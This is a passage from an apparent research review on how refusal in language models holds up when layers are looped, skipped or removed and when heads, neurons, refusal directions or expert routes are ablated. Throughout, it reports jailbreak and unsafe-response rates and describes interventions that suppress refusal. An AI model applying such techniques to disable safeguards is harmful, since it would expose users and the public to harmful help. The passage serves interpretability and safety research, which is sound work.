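| 16 loops | +0.568 | 0.031 | +0.531 | 0.023 |
| 32 loops | +0.570 | 0.031 | +0.532 | 0.019 |

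After final-loop training, Huginn could run a quarter of its usual loops with almost no rise in harmful compliance. The rate rose sharply only at four loops. Random-loop training kept harmful compliance at or below 0.040 at every depth, but at one loop the refusal gap was practically zero, so the model refused harmful and harmless requests about equally often. From four loops upwards, the gap was slightly smaller after random-loop training than after final-loop training. On this model, random-loop training reduced harmful compliance but increased refusals of harmless requests.

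Wang and colleagues tried a closely related method and found no benefit. They used direct preference optimisation and averaged the loss over Ouro's four loops. Choosing a loop at random with equal probability gives the same training signal on average:

$$\mathbb{E}_k\big[\mathcal{L}^{(k)}\big] = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4}\mathcal{L}^{(k)}$$

The different results must therefore come from something else, such as the training data, the starting model or the choice of measure. On Ouro-1.4B, 21.9% of adversarial prompts succeeded after training with the averaged method, compared with 21.1% after ordinary preference training. But Wang and colleagues did not report how often the model trained with the averaged method refused harmless requests, the measure on which random-loop training had made the largest difference on Ouro.

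They did report such refusals in models given supervised safety training on the final loop only. After this training, Ouro-1.4B refused 1.2 percent of harmless requests at four loops, 62.8 percent at two and 1.2 percent at one. Training at one depth can change behaviour at another in ways that are hard to predict. Their method, SafeBridge, gives each later loop a few adjustable weights and lets some later loops reuse the second loop's state. It cut harmful replies to direct requests to 1.5 percent or less at two, three and four loops. At one loop, which received no direct safety training, the rate was still about 15 percent in the smaller model and 17 percent in the larger.

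## Skipping and repeating layers in ordinary models

Ouro was trained so that it could stop after any of its loops. An ordinary dense transformer has no such training, but it can often still answer a question correctly when it skips some layers or runs others twice. Developers of layer-skipping systems use this to save computation, and they have tested their systems mainly on tasks such as mathematics. *SafeDepth* (Li and Harris, 2026) also tested safety. On WildJailbreak, a set of harmful requests, Llama 3 8B gave unsafe responses 8.33 percent of the time, compared with 41.67 percent for FlexiDepth and 31.25 percent for DiffSkip, two layer-skipping systems built on the same model.

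### Many layer sequences give the right answer

If a model has $D$ layers and layer $i$ computes the function $f_i$, a normal run applies $f_0$, then $f_1$, and so on up to $f_{D-1}$. Li, Li and Zhou (2025), in *Skip a Layer or Loop it?*, looked for a separate sequence for each question. A sequence $\pi = (i_1, \dots, i_K)$ computes

$$F_\pi = f_{i_K} \circ \cdots \circ f_{i_1}$$

In a six-layer model, for example, the sequence (0, 1, 3, 4, 4, 5) skips layer 2 and runs layer 4 twice without changing the weights.

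The method is called Chain-of-Layers. For each question, a search program started from the normal layer order and tried sequences that skipped or repeated blocks of up to four layers. It checked each sequence's answer against the answer key and favoured sequences that were correct and short. For more than 75 percent of the questions that the models already answered correctly, it found a shorter sequence that also gave the correct answer. For more than 60 percent of the questions that they had got wrong, it found a sequence that gave the correct answer.

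These figures overstate how well skipping works, because the search uses the answer key. On ARC-Easy, a set of mostly four-option science questions, the six models ordinarily scored between 24.8 and 76.0 percent, but all six scored exactly 95.8 percent after the search. Eleven random guesses at a four-option question would include the right answer just as often, since $1 - 0.75^{11}$ is 0.958. The modified model gets many attempts while the ordinary model gets one, as with the any-layer count in early decoding.

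A follow-up with almost the same title, *Skip a Layer or Loop It?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026), renamed the method Program-of-Layers. The search again found shorter working sequences, this time for 71.9 percent of the questions the models already answered correctly. For a fairer test, the researchers then trained a small network to choose a sequence from the question alone. With one attempt per question, Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy rose from 51.1 to 54.6 percent on the easiest mathematics problems and from 26.1 to 26.9 percent on the hardest. On a 24-layer Qwen model, the chosen sequences averaged 23.3 to 23.8 layer runs, so they rearranged the computation more than they shortened it.

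Neither study measured refusal. The first used science questions and mathematics, and the second used mathematics and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. In the second, Li and colleagues recommend evaluating safety before using the method in high-stakes settings. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) also counts a sequence as valid if it gives the correct prediction. A sequence chosen this way could leave out a layer that matters only for refusal without changing its score.

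### Layer-skipping systems and jailbreaks

FlexiDepth uses a small trained network, called a router, to determine from each token's internal state whether to run a layer for that token. If the token skips the layer, another small trained network, called an adapter, processes the state instead. The original weights stay frozen, and FlexiDepth can skip only the last 16 of Llama 3 8B's 32 layers. *Average-Depth Variable Execution via Request-Local Token Routing* (2026) measured 1,000 ordinary replies and found that 89.18 percent of layers ran on average, so a typical token skipped three or four.

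DiffSkip skips only the MLP part of a layer. Li and Harris also tested two methods that permanently shorten Llama 3 8B to 24 layers. ShortGPT deletes the layers with the lowest importance scores, and LaCo merges layers. For Qwen 2.5 7B, Li and Harris tested Router-Tuning, which adds trained routers. WildGuard, a safety classifier, evaluated all the replies.

| Model | Unsafe, WildJailbreak | Unsafe, HarmBench jailbreaks | Unsafe, plain HarmBench | Unsafe, StrongREJECT | Refuses harmless, XSTest | School maths | Repetitive text, WildJailbreak |
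|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, all layers | 8.33% | 9.00% | 3.77% | 0.32% | 4.40% | 70.36% | 0.00% |
| FlexiDepth | 41.67% | 55.44% | 11.95% | 1.60% | 12.00% | 65.66% | 4.17% |
| DiffSkip | 31.25% | 45.56% | 11.95% | 2.24% | 12.00% | 63.28% | 91.67% |
| ShortGPT | 60.42% | 87.00% | 70.44% | 73.16% | 76.80% | 2.05% | 97.92% |
| LaCo | 41.67% | 62.94% | 20.75% | 25.88% | 46.40% | 2.58% | 88.54% |
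| Qwen 2.5 7B, all layers | 52.08% | 38.25% | 4.40% | 1.92% | 4.00% | 70.74% | 0.00% |
| Router-Tuning, whole layers | 72.92% | 63.94% | 81.13% | 69.01% | 1.60% | 72.02% | 2.08% |

FlexiDepth became less safe mainly on disguised requests. It gave unsafe responses to only 1.60 percent of the plain harmful requests in StrongREJECT, but to 55.44 percent of HarmBench requests wrapped in human-written jailbreaks. The published WildJailbreak examples also hide the request in fiction or role-play. DiffSkip shows the same pattern, so in these two systems skipping layers mostly weakened the model's resistance to jailbreaks and left its refusal of openly harmful requests largely in place.

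Part of the rise in unsafe responses on WildJailbreak reflects a general shift towards answering. Refusals of harmless requests in that collection fell by 16 points, from 21.88 percent for the full model to 5.47 percent for FlexiDepth, while unsafe responses rose by 33 points. On XSTest, however, refusals of harmless requests rose from 4.40 to 12.00 percent, so FlexiDepth also became worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

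DiffSkip, ShortGPT and LaCo produced repetitive text in more than 88 percent of their WildJailbreak replies, and the unsafe rates include those replies. WildGuard's labels probably mean little on such broken text. It marked 73.16 percent of ShortGPT's StrongREJECT replies as unsafe and 76.80 percent of its XSTest replies as refusals, which, taken literally, would mean that the model mostly helps with harmful requests and refuses harmless ones. In Azizi and colleagues' tests, a different classifier labelled a damaged Qwen3's meaningless syllables as refusals.

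DiffSkip's repetition may be less serious. It repeated itself in 94.92 percent of its maths replies but still solved 63.28 percent of the problems, so it probably gave an answer and then failed to stop. Its unsafe replies may therefore give real help with harmful requests. FlexiDepth rarely repeated itself and kept most of its mathematical ability, so it is the clearest evidence that skipping layers can weaken refusal in a working Llama model.

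### Restoring the skipped layers

Li and Harris tested when skipping matters by forcing FlexiDepth to run every layer its router would have skipped. They did this while the model read the prompt, while it wrote the reply, or during both.

| When all layers ran | Unsafe, WildJailbreak | Unsafe, HarmBench | Unsafe, JailbreakBench | Refuses harmless, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never (normal FlexiDepth) | 41.67% | 11.9% | 2.0% | 12.0% |
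| While reading the prompt | 9.6% | 5.0% | 1.0% | 27.6% |
| While writing the reply | 36.4% | 13.2% | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| Throughout | 7.6% | 5.0% | 2.0% | 7.2% |

Most of the damage came from skipping layers while the model processed the prompt. This makes sense because every token of the reply depends on the states computed for the prompt. But restoring the layers only for the prompt more than doubled refusals of harmless requests, so the model refused more often but less selectively. Restoring them for both the prompt and the reply kept the unsafe rate on WildJailbreak low and cut refusals of harmless requests to 7.2 percent.

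The researchers also restored layers 17 to 32 one at a time. Restoring layer 18 or layer 20 for the whole prompt cut unsafe WildJailbreak responses from 50.0 to 21.9 percent. Restoring layer 23 cut them only to 46.9 percent, restoring layer 32 made no difference, and restoring some layers increased them. Restoring layer 18 only for the reply had no effect. The researchers conclude that safety depends on which layers run, not just on how many.

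The evidence about individual layers is thin. The percentages are consistent with a test of 32 requests, in which unsafe replies fell from 16 (50.0 percent) to 7 (21.9 percent) in one case and only to 15 (46.9 percent) in another. Restoring different layers may also have added different amounts of computation. If the router had skipped layer 18 for most tokens and layer 32 for hardly any, restoring layer 18 would have added far more.

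### Answering after recognising harm

FlexiDepth always runs the first 16 layers, so when it processes a prompt, its state at layer 16 is the same as the original model's. A probe at that layer separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUC of 0.946. Any loss of safety must therefore arise after layer 16, when the information about harm is already present. At layer 20, the probe's score still indicated danger on 62 of 200 harmful prompts that the model went on to answer harmfully.

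Li and Harris then had the model either run or skip a single later layer while it read a prompt. In one example, the model refused to write a fake news report about a disaster when it ran layer 21, but wrote the report when it skipped that layer. Among cases where two judges agreed, skipping one layer turned only six of 176 refusals, or about 3 percent, into harmful answers. One would expect this if many layers each contribute a little to refusal, so that skipping one changes only borderline cases.

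In another test, the researchers took the layer-16 state from a request about exploiting login flaws and inserted it into a run on a request about repairing them. The model opened with a phrase that sounded like a refusal but then discussed repairs. A random state of the same size did not have this effect. The result suggests that the state can carry a tendency to refuse separately from the topic, but the test used only one pair of prompts.

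### How SafeDepth decides what to skip

SafeDepth is Li and Harris's own layer-skipping system, and its training includes safety as well as accuracy. It keeps Llama 3 8B's weights frozen and can skip any of the 32 layers. When token $t$ skips layer $\ell$, an adapter estimates the state that the layer would have produced:

$$\tilde h_{t,\ell+1} = h_{t,\ell} + W_\ell^{\mathrm{up}}\,\sigma\big(W_\ell^{\mathrm{down}}\,\mathrm{LN}(h_{t,\ell})\big)$$

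Here $h_{t,\ell}$ is the state entering the layer, and LN rescales it. The matrix $W_\ell^{\mathrm{down}}$ maps the rescaled state to a shorter vector, $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function, and $W_\ell^{\mathrm{up}}$ expands the vector back to the original length. This takes much less computation than running the layer. SafeDepth also computes the skipped layer's keys and values, the vectors that attention uses to pass information from this token to later ones. Without them, accuracy in school mathematics fell to 0.83 percent.

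The router's inputs are the token's state, the layer's position in the stack, and whether the model is processing the prompt or generating the reply. It outputs one probability for running the layer and one for skipping it, and the model does whichever is more probable.

Before router training, the adapters learn to imitate the output of complete layers. In the first training phase, the router and adapters learn together to predict ordinary text and match the full model's predictions while running as few layers as possible. The second phase adjusts only the router. When SafeDepth gives an unsafe reply, the training procedure reverses the router's decision to run or skip one layer across the whole prompt, then generates a new reply. If the new reply is safe, the procedure tests that layer one token at a time to find which decisions caused the change. The router then learns to prefer the decisions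 that led to safe replies. The training data also includes harmless requests and maths problems to discourage unnecessary refusals and wrong answers.

| Measure | Llama 3 8B, all layers | FlexiDepth | SafeDepth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, WildJailbreak | 8.33% | 41.67% | 30.21% |
| Unsafe, HarmBench jailbreaks | 9.00% | 55.44% | 25.25% |
| Refuses harmless, WildJailbreak | 21.88% | 5.47% | 8.59% |
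| Refuses harmless, XSTest | 4.40% | 12.00% | 4.00% |
| School maths | 70.36% | 65.66% | 66.64% |
| MMLU exam | 66.95% | 65.52% | 58.79% |
| Trillions of operations, WildJailbreak | 3.969 | 7.072 | 5.340 |
| Trillions of operations, school maths | 3.697 | 3.193 | 2.598 |

SafeDepth was safer than FlexiDepth and refused fewer harmless XSTest requests, but it gave unsafe responses on WildJailbreak more than three times as often as the full model. The percentages fit a test of 96 requests, which would mean SafeDepth gave 29 unsafe replies, one fewer than DiffSkip. SafeDepth also lost eight points on MMLU, while FlexiDepth avoided most of that loss. On harmful requests, SafeDepth saved no computation compared with the full model, because it refused less often and refusals are short. Its replies averaged 252 tokens, compared with the full model's 123.

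### Whether the added training is to blame

FlexiDepth skips layers of Llama 3 8B, but it also adds trained routers and adapters. *Dr.LLM* (2025) notes that systems of this kind need hundreds of thousands of training examples. Training on even harmless data can weaken refusal, so the rise in unsafe responses could come partly from the training.

The restoration tests rule out lasting damage to the original model. FlexiDepth's training left Llama's weights unchanged, and with every layer restored the unsafe rate on WildJailbreak was 7.6 percent, close to the full model's 8.33 percent. The two figures seem to come from different numbers of requests, since 7.6 percent is 19 out of 250 and 8.33 percent is 8 out of 96. The restored model also refused 7.2 percent of harmless XSTest requests, while the original refused 4.40 percent, although identical computation should give identical replies. These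 discrepancies are small compared with the 33-point rise.

But restoring a layer also disables its adapter, so the tests cannot show whether FlexiDepth answers harmful requests because a layer is missing or because the adapter pushes the hidden state towards answering.

SafeDepth's second training phase provides better evidence that the choice of layers matters, because it changes the router but not the adapters. Adding that phase reduced the rate of unsafe responses to WildJailbreak requests from 46.80 to 30.21 percent, and the rate of refusals of harmless XSTest requests from 15.20 to 4.00 percent. The WildJailbreak figures may again come from different numbers of requests, so the size of that improvement is uncertain. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) reports a similar effect with a method that removes smaller structures for each prompt. With the same amount of computation,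 refusal rates were up to 50 percent higher when the method kept the structures most important for safety.

Router-Tuning gives more reason to suspect that training contributed to the loss of refusals. When it skipped whole layers of Qwen 2.5 7B, unsafe responses to plain StrongREJECT requests rose from 1.92 to 69.01 percent. Accuracy in school mathematics rose slightly, from 70.74 to 72.02 percent, and the score on HellaSwag, the test of everyday inference, rose from 71.18 to 76.84 percent. These gains suggest that training also changed how the model answers, although skipping layers may sometimes improve a score. Li and Harris did not report a restoration test for this system, so it is unclear whether running every layer would bring back its refusals.

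### Why some dense models keep refusing

Azizi and colleagues removed one or two layers from small Qwen models and found that the models lost mathematical ability before refusal. This is compatible with the FlexiDepth results, because the experiments differ in almost every respect that could affect refusal. A third study, *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026), permanently removed layers from several families of small dense models. The models' refusal rates on unsafe prompts fell from 66–97 percent to 29–51 percent.

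| Study | Layers left out | Added training | Harmful requests | Treatment of broken text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azizi and colleagues | The same layers for every token | None | Plain | Removed by a repetition filter |
| Li and Harris, FlexiDepth | Chosen for each token from layers 17–32 | Routers and adapters | Plain and jailbreak | Judged with the other replies |
| *What Breaks and What Comes Back* | The same layers for every token | None before the first test | Unsafe prompts | Counts as non-refusal unless it contains a refusal phrase |

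The choice of requests may explain much of the disagreement. On StrongREJECT's plain requests, 98.4 percent of FlexiDepth's responses were not unsafe, compared with 99.7 percent for the full model. FlexiDepth kept 93 percent of the full model's accuracy in mathematics, so by this measure it also lost more mathematical ability than refusal. Its large loss of refusal appeared on jailbreaks, which Azizi and colleagues tried on looped models but not on their dense controls. The Qwen models might also have lost resistance to jailbreaks without showing it on plain requests.

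The choice of layers also matters. Garcia found that removing some layers damages ordinary text far more than removing others. FlexiDepth leaves the first half of the network intact and skips layers only where the router allows it. Removing a fixed layer for every token lacks this flexibility, and may damage the model's mathematical ability before it damages refusal.

The choice of scoring method can reverse the apparent result in a badly damaged model. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* searched for refusal phrases, so a meaningless reply would usually lower the refusal rate, whereas the classifier that labelled Qwen3's syllables as refusals would raise it. The phrase search agreed with a human reader on 92 percent of 240 replies, but the reader checked only for refusal, not for harmful help.

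That study also shows why refusals of harmless requests matter. Its unmodified Qwen model refused 97 percent of unsafe prompts and 51 percent of harmless ones, a refusal gap of 46 points. After layer removal and retraining without safety data, it refused 50 percent of unsafe prompts and 6 percent of harmless ones, a gap of 44 points. The model refused far fewer unsafe prompts, but it distinguished them from harmless ones almost as well as before.

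Researchers could separate the effect of skipping layers from the effect of training by recording which layers FlexiDepth skips for each token and skipping the same ones in Llama 3 8B. They would use new adapters, trained only to reproduce the skipped layers' output. Removing the adapters altogether would not be a fair test, because SafeDepth solved only 4.02 percent of the maths problems without them. Another version could skip different layers that reduce mathematical ability by the same amount. Researchers would need to test every version on the same plain requests, jailbreaks and harmless requests, with the same judge and a filter for broken text. If refusal still fell faster than mathematical ability with the new adapters, the missing layers would be the likely cause. If that happened only with FlexiDepth's own adapters, the cause would be their training.

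## Removing attention heads, neurons and single layers

When Li and Harris skipped a model's later layers one at a time, only about 3 percent of refusals turned into harmful answers. Refusal may depend on many components at once, or on a few that a layer-by-layer test misses. Researchers have looked for those few by removing attention heads, MLP neurons and whole attention layers. Removing one component rarely stops a model from refusing, but other components may be compensating for its loss.

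### Compensation and the Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this problem in a 7-billion-parameter language model at Google DeepMind. They gave the model the beginnings of factual statements, such as one about which sport a named player plays, and measured each layer's contribution to the model's preferred next word in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's output itself adds to that word's score. The total effect is how far the score falls when the researchers replace the layer's output with its output on other prompts and let all later layers react.

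For most prompts and layers, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than the direct effect. It should be at least as large, since the removal also deprives later layers of input. In one example, after an attention layer's output was removed, the attention layer two steps later added more to the preferred word's score than before. This is called the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one. The later attention layer made up for only part of the loss. Late MLPs, which normally lowered the preferred word's score, lowered it less after the removal, and this offset more of the loss.

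Some training methods randomly switch off parts of a network, which could train the remaining parts to compensate. McGrath and colleagues' model was trained without such methods, so compensation can arise without them.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that later components oppose the removed one all along. On their account, removing it only takes away what the later components were reacting to, and does not cause them to take over its role. Suppose component A adds 4 units to a score, and component B adds 3 units minus half of what A adds. In the intact model, B adds 1 unit and the total is 5. Without A, B adds 3 units and the total is 3. B's contribution has tripled, but B still follows the same rule. Anyone who measured only the fall in the total would credit A with 2 units instead of 4.

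Removing A completely gives only two points of comparison, so it cannot distinguish B's fixed rule from a backup that switches on. Ahmad and colleagues therefore changed the signal in steps. They gave models pairs of true and false statements that differed in one detail, and found one or two neurons in each model that carried just over half of the true-or-false verdict. They then set the signal in those neurons to a strength $\lambda$, where 1 is the normal value, 0 carries no information about truth, and −1 is the value for the opposite statement. A later unit $r$ contributed

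$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Here $\mathrm{own}_r$ is the part of the unit's contribution that does not depend on the signal, and $\gamma_r$ is the unit's response to the signal. For component B, $\mathrm{own}_r$ is 3 and $\gamma_r$ is −2. A negative $\gamma_r$ means that the unit counteracts the signal even when no components have been removed.

Across four models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, 68 of 81 later units responded reliably to the signal, and 52 of those opposed it. Straight lines fitted at three strengths predicted the contributions at two strengths in between, with a median error of 9 percent of each unit's range. A backup that switched on only after a large loss would not produce a straight line. The researchers chose the units because they promote or suppress words about truth, so the proportion opposing the signal may differ elsewhere.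 They studied factual verdicts, and refusal may work differently. Under either explanation, a small drop after removal does not prove that the component contributed little.

### Two heads that can each be spared

A removal test can miss an important component even when no other component compensates for its loss. Suppose two attention heads each add 3 units along the refusal direction, and the model refuses whenever the total is above 2. Removing either head leaves a total of 3, so the model still refuses.

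| Heads still running | Refusal signal | Model refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 6 | Yes |
| Only the first | 3 | Yes |
| Only the second | 3 | Yes |
| Neither | 0 | No |

Each of the two heads carries half of the signal, but removing either one leaves the refusal rate unchanged. On Barez and colleagues' measure of necessity, each head scores 0 and the pair scores 1. Researchers could discover this by removing both heads, or by measuring the signal, which halves when either head is removed. The compute needed to test combinations grows quickly, because a model with 336 heads has 56,280 possible pairs and more than 6 million groups of three.

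### Searching for a head that refusal needs

Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, removed each of the 336 attention heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B, one at a time, and the refusal rate never fell. Kwon confirmed that the removals were taking effect by checking that they changed the model's next-token scores. Removing all the attention heads in a middle layer changed the scores about five times as much, but the model still refused every harmful request.

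When Kwon made larger removals, taking out the first attention layer or all of them, the replies no longer contained refusal phrases but were nonsense. With no attention layers, the model printed the same string for every prompt, harmful or harmless. A separate check for coherent text kept the nonsense replies from counting as compliance. Kwon also tested Phi-3-medium, a 14-billion-parameter model, and again found no single component whose removal selectively stopped refusal. Only removing the input layer lowered the refusal rate, and only partly.

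Kwon concludes that refusal has no compact basis among the heads, layers and directions tested. The search did not cover MLP neurons or sparse autoencoder features, and Kwon says either could still contain a compact mechanism. Because Kwon removed heads one at a time and counted refusals, the search would also have missed both heads in the example above.

The result is compatible with Arditi and colleagues' success in erasing one direction. In experiments with directions, Kwon mainly added vectors to try to restore refusal after forcing the model to begin its reply with agreement. Erasing a direction at every layer also removes every component's contribution to it, not just one head's.

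Removing heads in groups has also had little effect. In *Attention Is Where You Attack*, Srivastava and Panda (2026) removed up to 20 safety-associated heads from each of three models, which changed at most one of each model's 39 to 50 refusals.

An earlier experiment seems to contradict these results. *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2024) reports that altering a single attention head in Llama 2 7B raised the share of harmful requests the model didn't refuse from 4 to 64 percent. In Vicuna 7B, the share rose from 27 to 55 percent. The researchers chose the head separately for each request, so these figures don't show that one head controls refusal in general. But the paper also reports a rate of 72 percent after altering one head chosen for a whole set of requests.

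The way the head was altered probably explains part of the disagreement. One method spread the head's attention evenly over all the preceding text, and the other shrank its output almost to nothing. The first consistently weakened refusal more. A head with evenly spread attention still writes a vector into the residual stream, which the later layers process as usual, so the model may have stopped refusing because it received a misleading signal rather than because refusal needs the head. Shrinking the output is closer to removal, and it had less effect. Llama 2 may also depend more on individual heads than the newer models do.

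### Erasing each layer's own direction

Arditi and colleagues' erasure does not show whether the layer the direction came from has a special role. A small replication on Llama 3.1 8B tested this by comparing three kinds of erasure on 100 harmful requests.

| What the edit erased | Requests counted as answered | Refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| The source layer's direction, at every layer | 97 | −3.67 |
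| Each layer's own direction | 97 | −0.98 |
| Each layer's own direction, except at the source layer | 98 | −0.96 |

The few remaining "refusals" were compliant replies miscounted because they contained a word such as "cannot". The edit therefore did not need to include the source layer.

But leaving the source layer unedited is different from removing it. The residual stream goes from the source layer to the next layer, where the edit erases the next layer's own direction. If the two layers' directions are similar, this removes most of what was left unerased at the source layer. The experiment shows that erasure at the other 31 layers is enough to stop refusal, but not how much the source layer normally contributes. In a separate test that erased the direction at one layer at a time, erasing it at the source layer had the largest effect.

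The refusal score, which is computed from the model's token scores before it writes anything, also differed between methods with almost the same success rate. Erasing the source layer's direction everywhere pushed the score much further from refusal. Once a model has stopped refusing, further loss of the refusal signal doesn't change the success rate. The test covered one model and did not measure ordinary ability, so it can't rule out side effects.

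### Which components write the direction

In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) traced the refusal direction back to the attention and MLP parts that write it. They chose the layer at which erasing the direction worked best and studied all the parts before it. They removed only the portion of each part's output that lay along the refusal direction, so the part could still perform its other functions. They first edited every part, then restored parts one by one as long as this barely weakened the effect.

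The next table gives results on 512 harmful prompts not used in the search. Llama Guard 3 judged the replies. The last column shows how often the model gave harmful replies when the researchers edited only the parts outside the final set.

| Model | Parts in the final set | Share of earlier parts | Effect kept | Harmful replies, other parts edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 13 | 48.1% | 88.3% | 1.6% |
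| Phi-4 Mini | 11 | 37.9% | 96.5% | 3.3% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 10 | 28.6% | 100.5% | 17.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 11 | 28.2% | 90.9% | 34.6% |

Siu and colleagues call each set sufficient because editing it is enough to suppress refusal. In ablation terms, this shows that the set is necessary as a group. The last column is closer to a test of whether the set can produce refusal. Gemma 2 and Phi-4 almost always kept refusing when only the parts in the set could still write along the direction, so those parts supplied enough of the signal for refusal while the rest of the network ran. In Qwen3-4B, editing only the parts outside the set produced a substantial number of harmful replies, so those parts must also matter.

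The exact members of each set are partly arbitrary. When several parts were equally easy to restore, choosing a different one led to a different final set, although 8 to 12 parts appeared every time. Siu and colleagues do not claim to have found the smallest possible set, partly because removing one part can change the apparent importance of others. The count is also coarse, because each part is a whole attention or MLP block, which contains many heads or thousands of neurons.

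Attention supplied most of the difference between harmful and harmless requests. Some MLPs wrote against the refusal direction, much as Ahmad and colleagues' opposing units did against the truth signal. If those MLPs respond to the same attention blocks, removing a block would also weaken the opposition to refusal, so the fall in refusal would understate the block's contribution. Nobody seems to have tested this by changing the refusal signal in steps.

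The study's claim about dimensions is less convincing. Siu and colleagues kept only the largest entries of the refusal vector, enough to account for 95 percent of its squared length. These made up 51 to 54 percent of all entries and preserved 86 to 99 percent of the original effect. But a vector of random, normally distributed numbers would need about 55 percent of its entries to reach 95 percent, so the refusal vector is hardly more concentrated than a random one.

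A control experiment rotated the refusal vector at random but left the model's states unchanged, and the effect almost disappeared. But rotating only the vector gives a different direction, and erasing an arbitrary direction should have little effect anyway. Rotating the vector and the states together would test whether particular entries matter.

### Fifty neurons and the wording of a refusal

The most striking claim about a small refusal mechanism concerns MLP neurons, which Kwon did not test. *Perturbation Probing* (Liu, Li and Wu, 2026) removed 50 of the 350,208 MLP neurons in Qwen3-4B, or 0.014 percent, and changed the form of the reply to 80 percent of 520 harmful requests. Liu, Li and Wu had selected neurons that favoured words that open refusals and whose activity changed when they scrambled the letters of harmful keywords.

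Most of the changed replies still gave no harmful help. The three main outcomes were:

| Reply after removal | Number out of 520 | Typical content |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 296 | Calls the act illegal or unethical and describes the consequences |
| Unclear | 96 | Hedges, or begins a story or article on the topic |
| Harmful compliance | 3 | Still includes a disclaimer |

The unmodified model typically said that it could not help and that the act was illegal. Without the 50 neurons, it often left out the statement that it could not help but still said the act was illegal. In seven replies about suicide, the refusal became firmer. Liu and colleagues therefore conclude that the neurons control the form of a refusal rather than the decision to refuse.

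However, the figure of three may be too low. One unclear reply to a request for climate denial began an article called "The Climate Change Myth", which is arguably the help the user wanted. If all the unclear replies counted as harmful help, the rate would be 19 percent.

In the same paper, removing the neurons turned 12 of 14 refusals into "compliance" on the 16 prompts used to select them. Replies in that test stopped at 60 tokens. This result conflicts with the paper's main one unless the scoring counted warnings without the usual refusal phrase as compliance, which it may have done.

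The effect on the model's word scores is better established. Liu and colleagues subtracted the average score of words that open compliant replies from the average score of words that open refusals. On 200 new harmful prompts, removing the 50 neurons reduced this difference by 56.6 percent, while removing 50 random neurons from the same layers changed it by 0.2 percent. Removing the 10 highest-ranked neurons reduced it by 1.8 percent, and removing the top 20 by 39.7 percent. Elsewhere the paper reports a 56.2 percent drop from removing 10 neurons, so how many neurons matter may depend on the prompts.

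These neurons showed little sign of compensation. Where the effects were large enough to measure, the effect of removing two neurons together differed from the sum of their separate effects by about 2 percent on average. Neurons in the same MLP all receive the same input, so removing one cannot change another's output in that layer. The 50 neurons were also in the last fifth of the network, so few later layers could compensate. McGrath and colleagues saw compensation after removing an attention layer that had more layers after it.

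Other models depended less on such neurons. Removing the top 50 reduced the same score difference by 39 percent in Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B, and had no effect in Gemma 2 9B. Removing 1,000 neurons from the Llama model eliminated all 12 of its refusals but damaged about half of the replies. Within Qwen3-4B, the important neurons varied with the topic. A search using only prompts about suicide found a set that shared 66 percent of its neurons with the general set.

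Liu and colleagues work at Palo Alto Networks, whose security research group, Unit 42, draws a stronger conclusion in its summary, *Introducing a New Angle on LLM Safety*. The summary describes refusal as a thin layer that an attacker could disable, and recommends external filters, which the company sells. It leaves out the finding that only 3 of the 520 replies counted as harmful compliance, so a reader could easily mistake the 80 percent for the share of requests that received harmful help. External filters may be a sensible precaution, but this experiment is better evidence that the usual wording of a refusal is fragile than that the model's resistance to harmful requests is fragile.

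### How a group can matter when no member does

The two-head example extends to larger groups. If component $i$ adds $s_i$ to the refusal signal and the model refuses when the total is above a threshold $\theta$, the safety margin is

$$m = \sum_i s_i - \theta$$

Removing component $j$ alone stops a refusal only if $s_j$ is at least as large as $m$. Suppose that 10 of a model's 30 components each add 1 unit, the other 20 add nothing, and the threshold is 4. The margin is 6, so the model keeps refusing until it loses at least six of those ten. The ten components together control refusal, though no single one is necessary. Removing six components at random would stop refusal only about once in 2,800 attempts, so a random control would also make refusal look robust.

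This sum is only an approximation because real components interact, but it shows how Siu and colleagues can find a small controlling group in some models while Kwon finds no essential head in others. It also suggests that removing a component should first affect requests with a small margin, such as borderline requests and jailbreaks. A head that seems unimportant when a model refuses every plain request could therefore matter for a disguised one. Repeating Kwon's search on borderline requests and jailbreaks, while recording both the refusal signal and the refusal rate, would test this.

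## Changing which experts run in mixture-of-experts models

A dense model runs every head and neuron for every token unless a researcher removes some. A mixture-of-experts model divides most of its MLP weights among sub-networks called experts, and a router selects a few experts for each token, leaving most of the MLP weights unused. If refusal depended on a few experts, the model could stop refusing if the router selected different ones, even with no change to any weight.

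### How the router picks experts

In most layers of such a model, a set of parallel MLPs, called experts, replaces the single MLP. The router is usually one small matrix $\Psi$. It multiplies the token's state $x$ to give each expert a score, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities $p$ that add up to 1. Only the $k$ experts with the highest probabilities run, and the layer adds their weighted outputs to the residual stream:

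$$y = \sum_{e \in \text{top-}k} p_e\,\mathrm{FFN}_e(x), \qquad p = \mathrm{softmax}(\Psi x)$$

Suppose a layer has four experts and runs two for each token. A token with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 gets probabilities of 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03, so the layer computes 0.64 times the output of expert 1 plus 0.24 times the output of expert 2. If the next token's scores are 0, −1, 2 and 1, the layer runs experts 3 and 4, so the two tokens share no MLP weights in that layer, though they still use the same attention weights.

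The number of possible routes depends on the model's design. The most detailed study of refusal in this architecture covers the three models below.

| Model | Layers | Experts per layer | Experts run per token | Possible sets per layer | Parameters used per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 24 | 32 | 4 | 35,960 | 3.6 of 20.3 billion |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 32 | 8 | 2 | 28 | 12.9 of 46.7 billion |
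| OLMoE 1B-7B | 16 | 64 | 8 | 4.4 billion | 1.3 of 6.9 billion |

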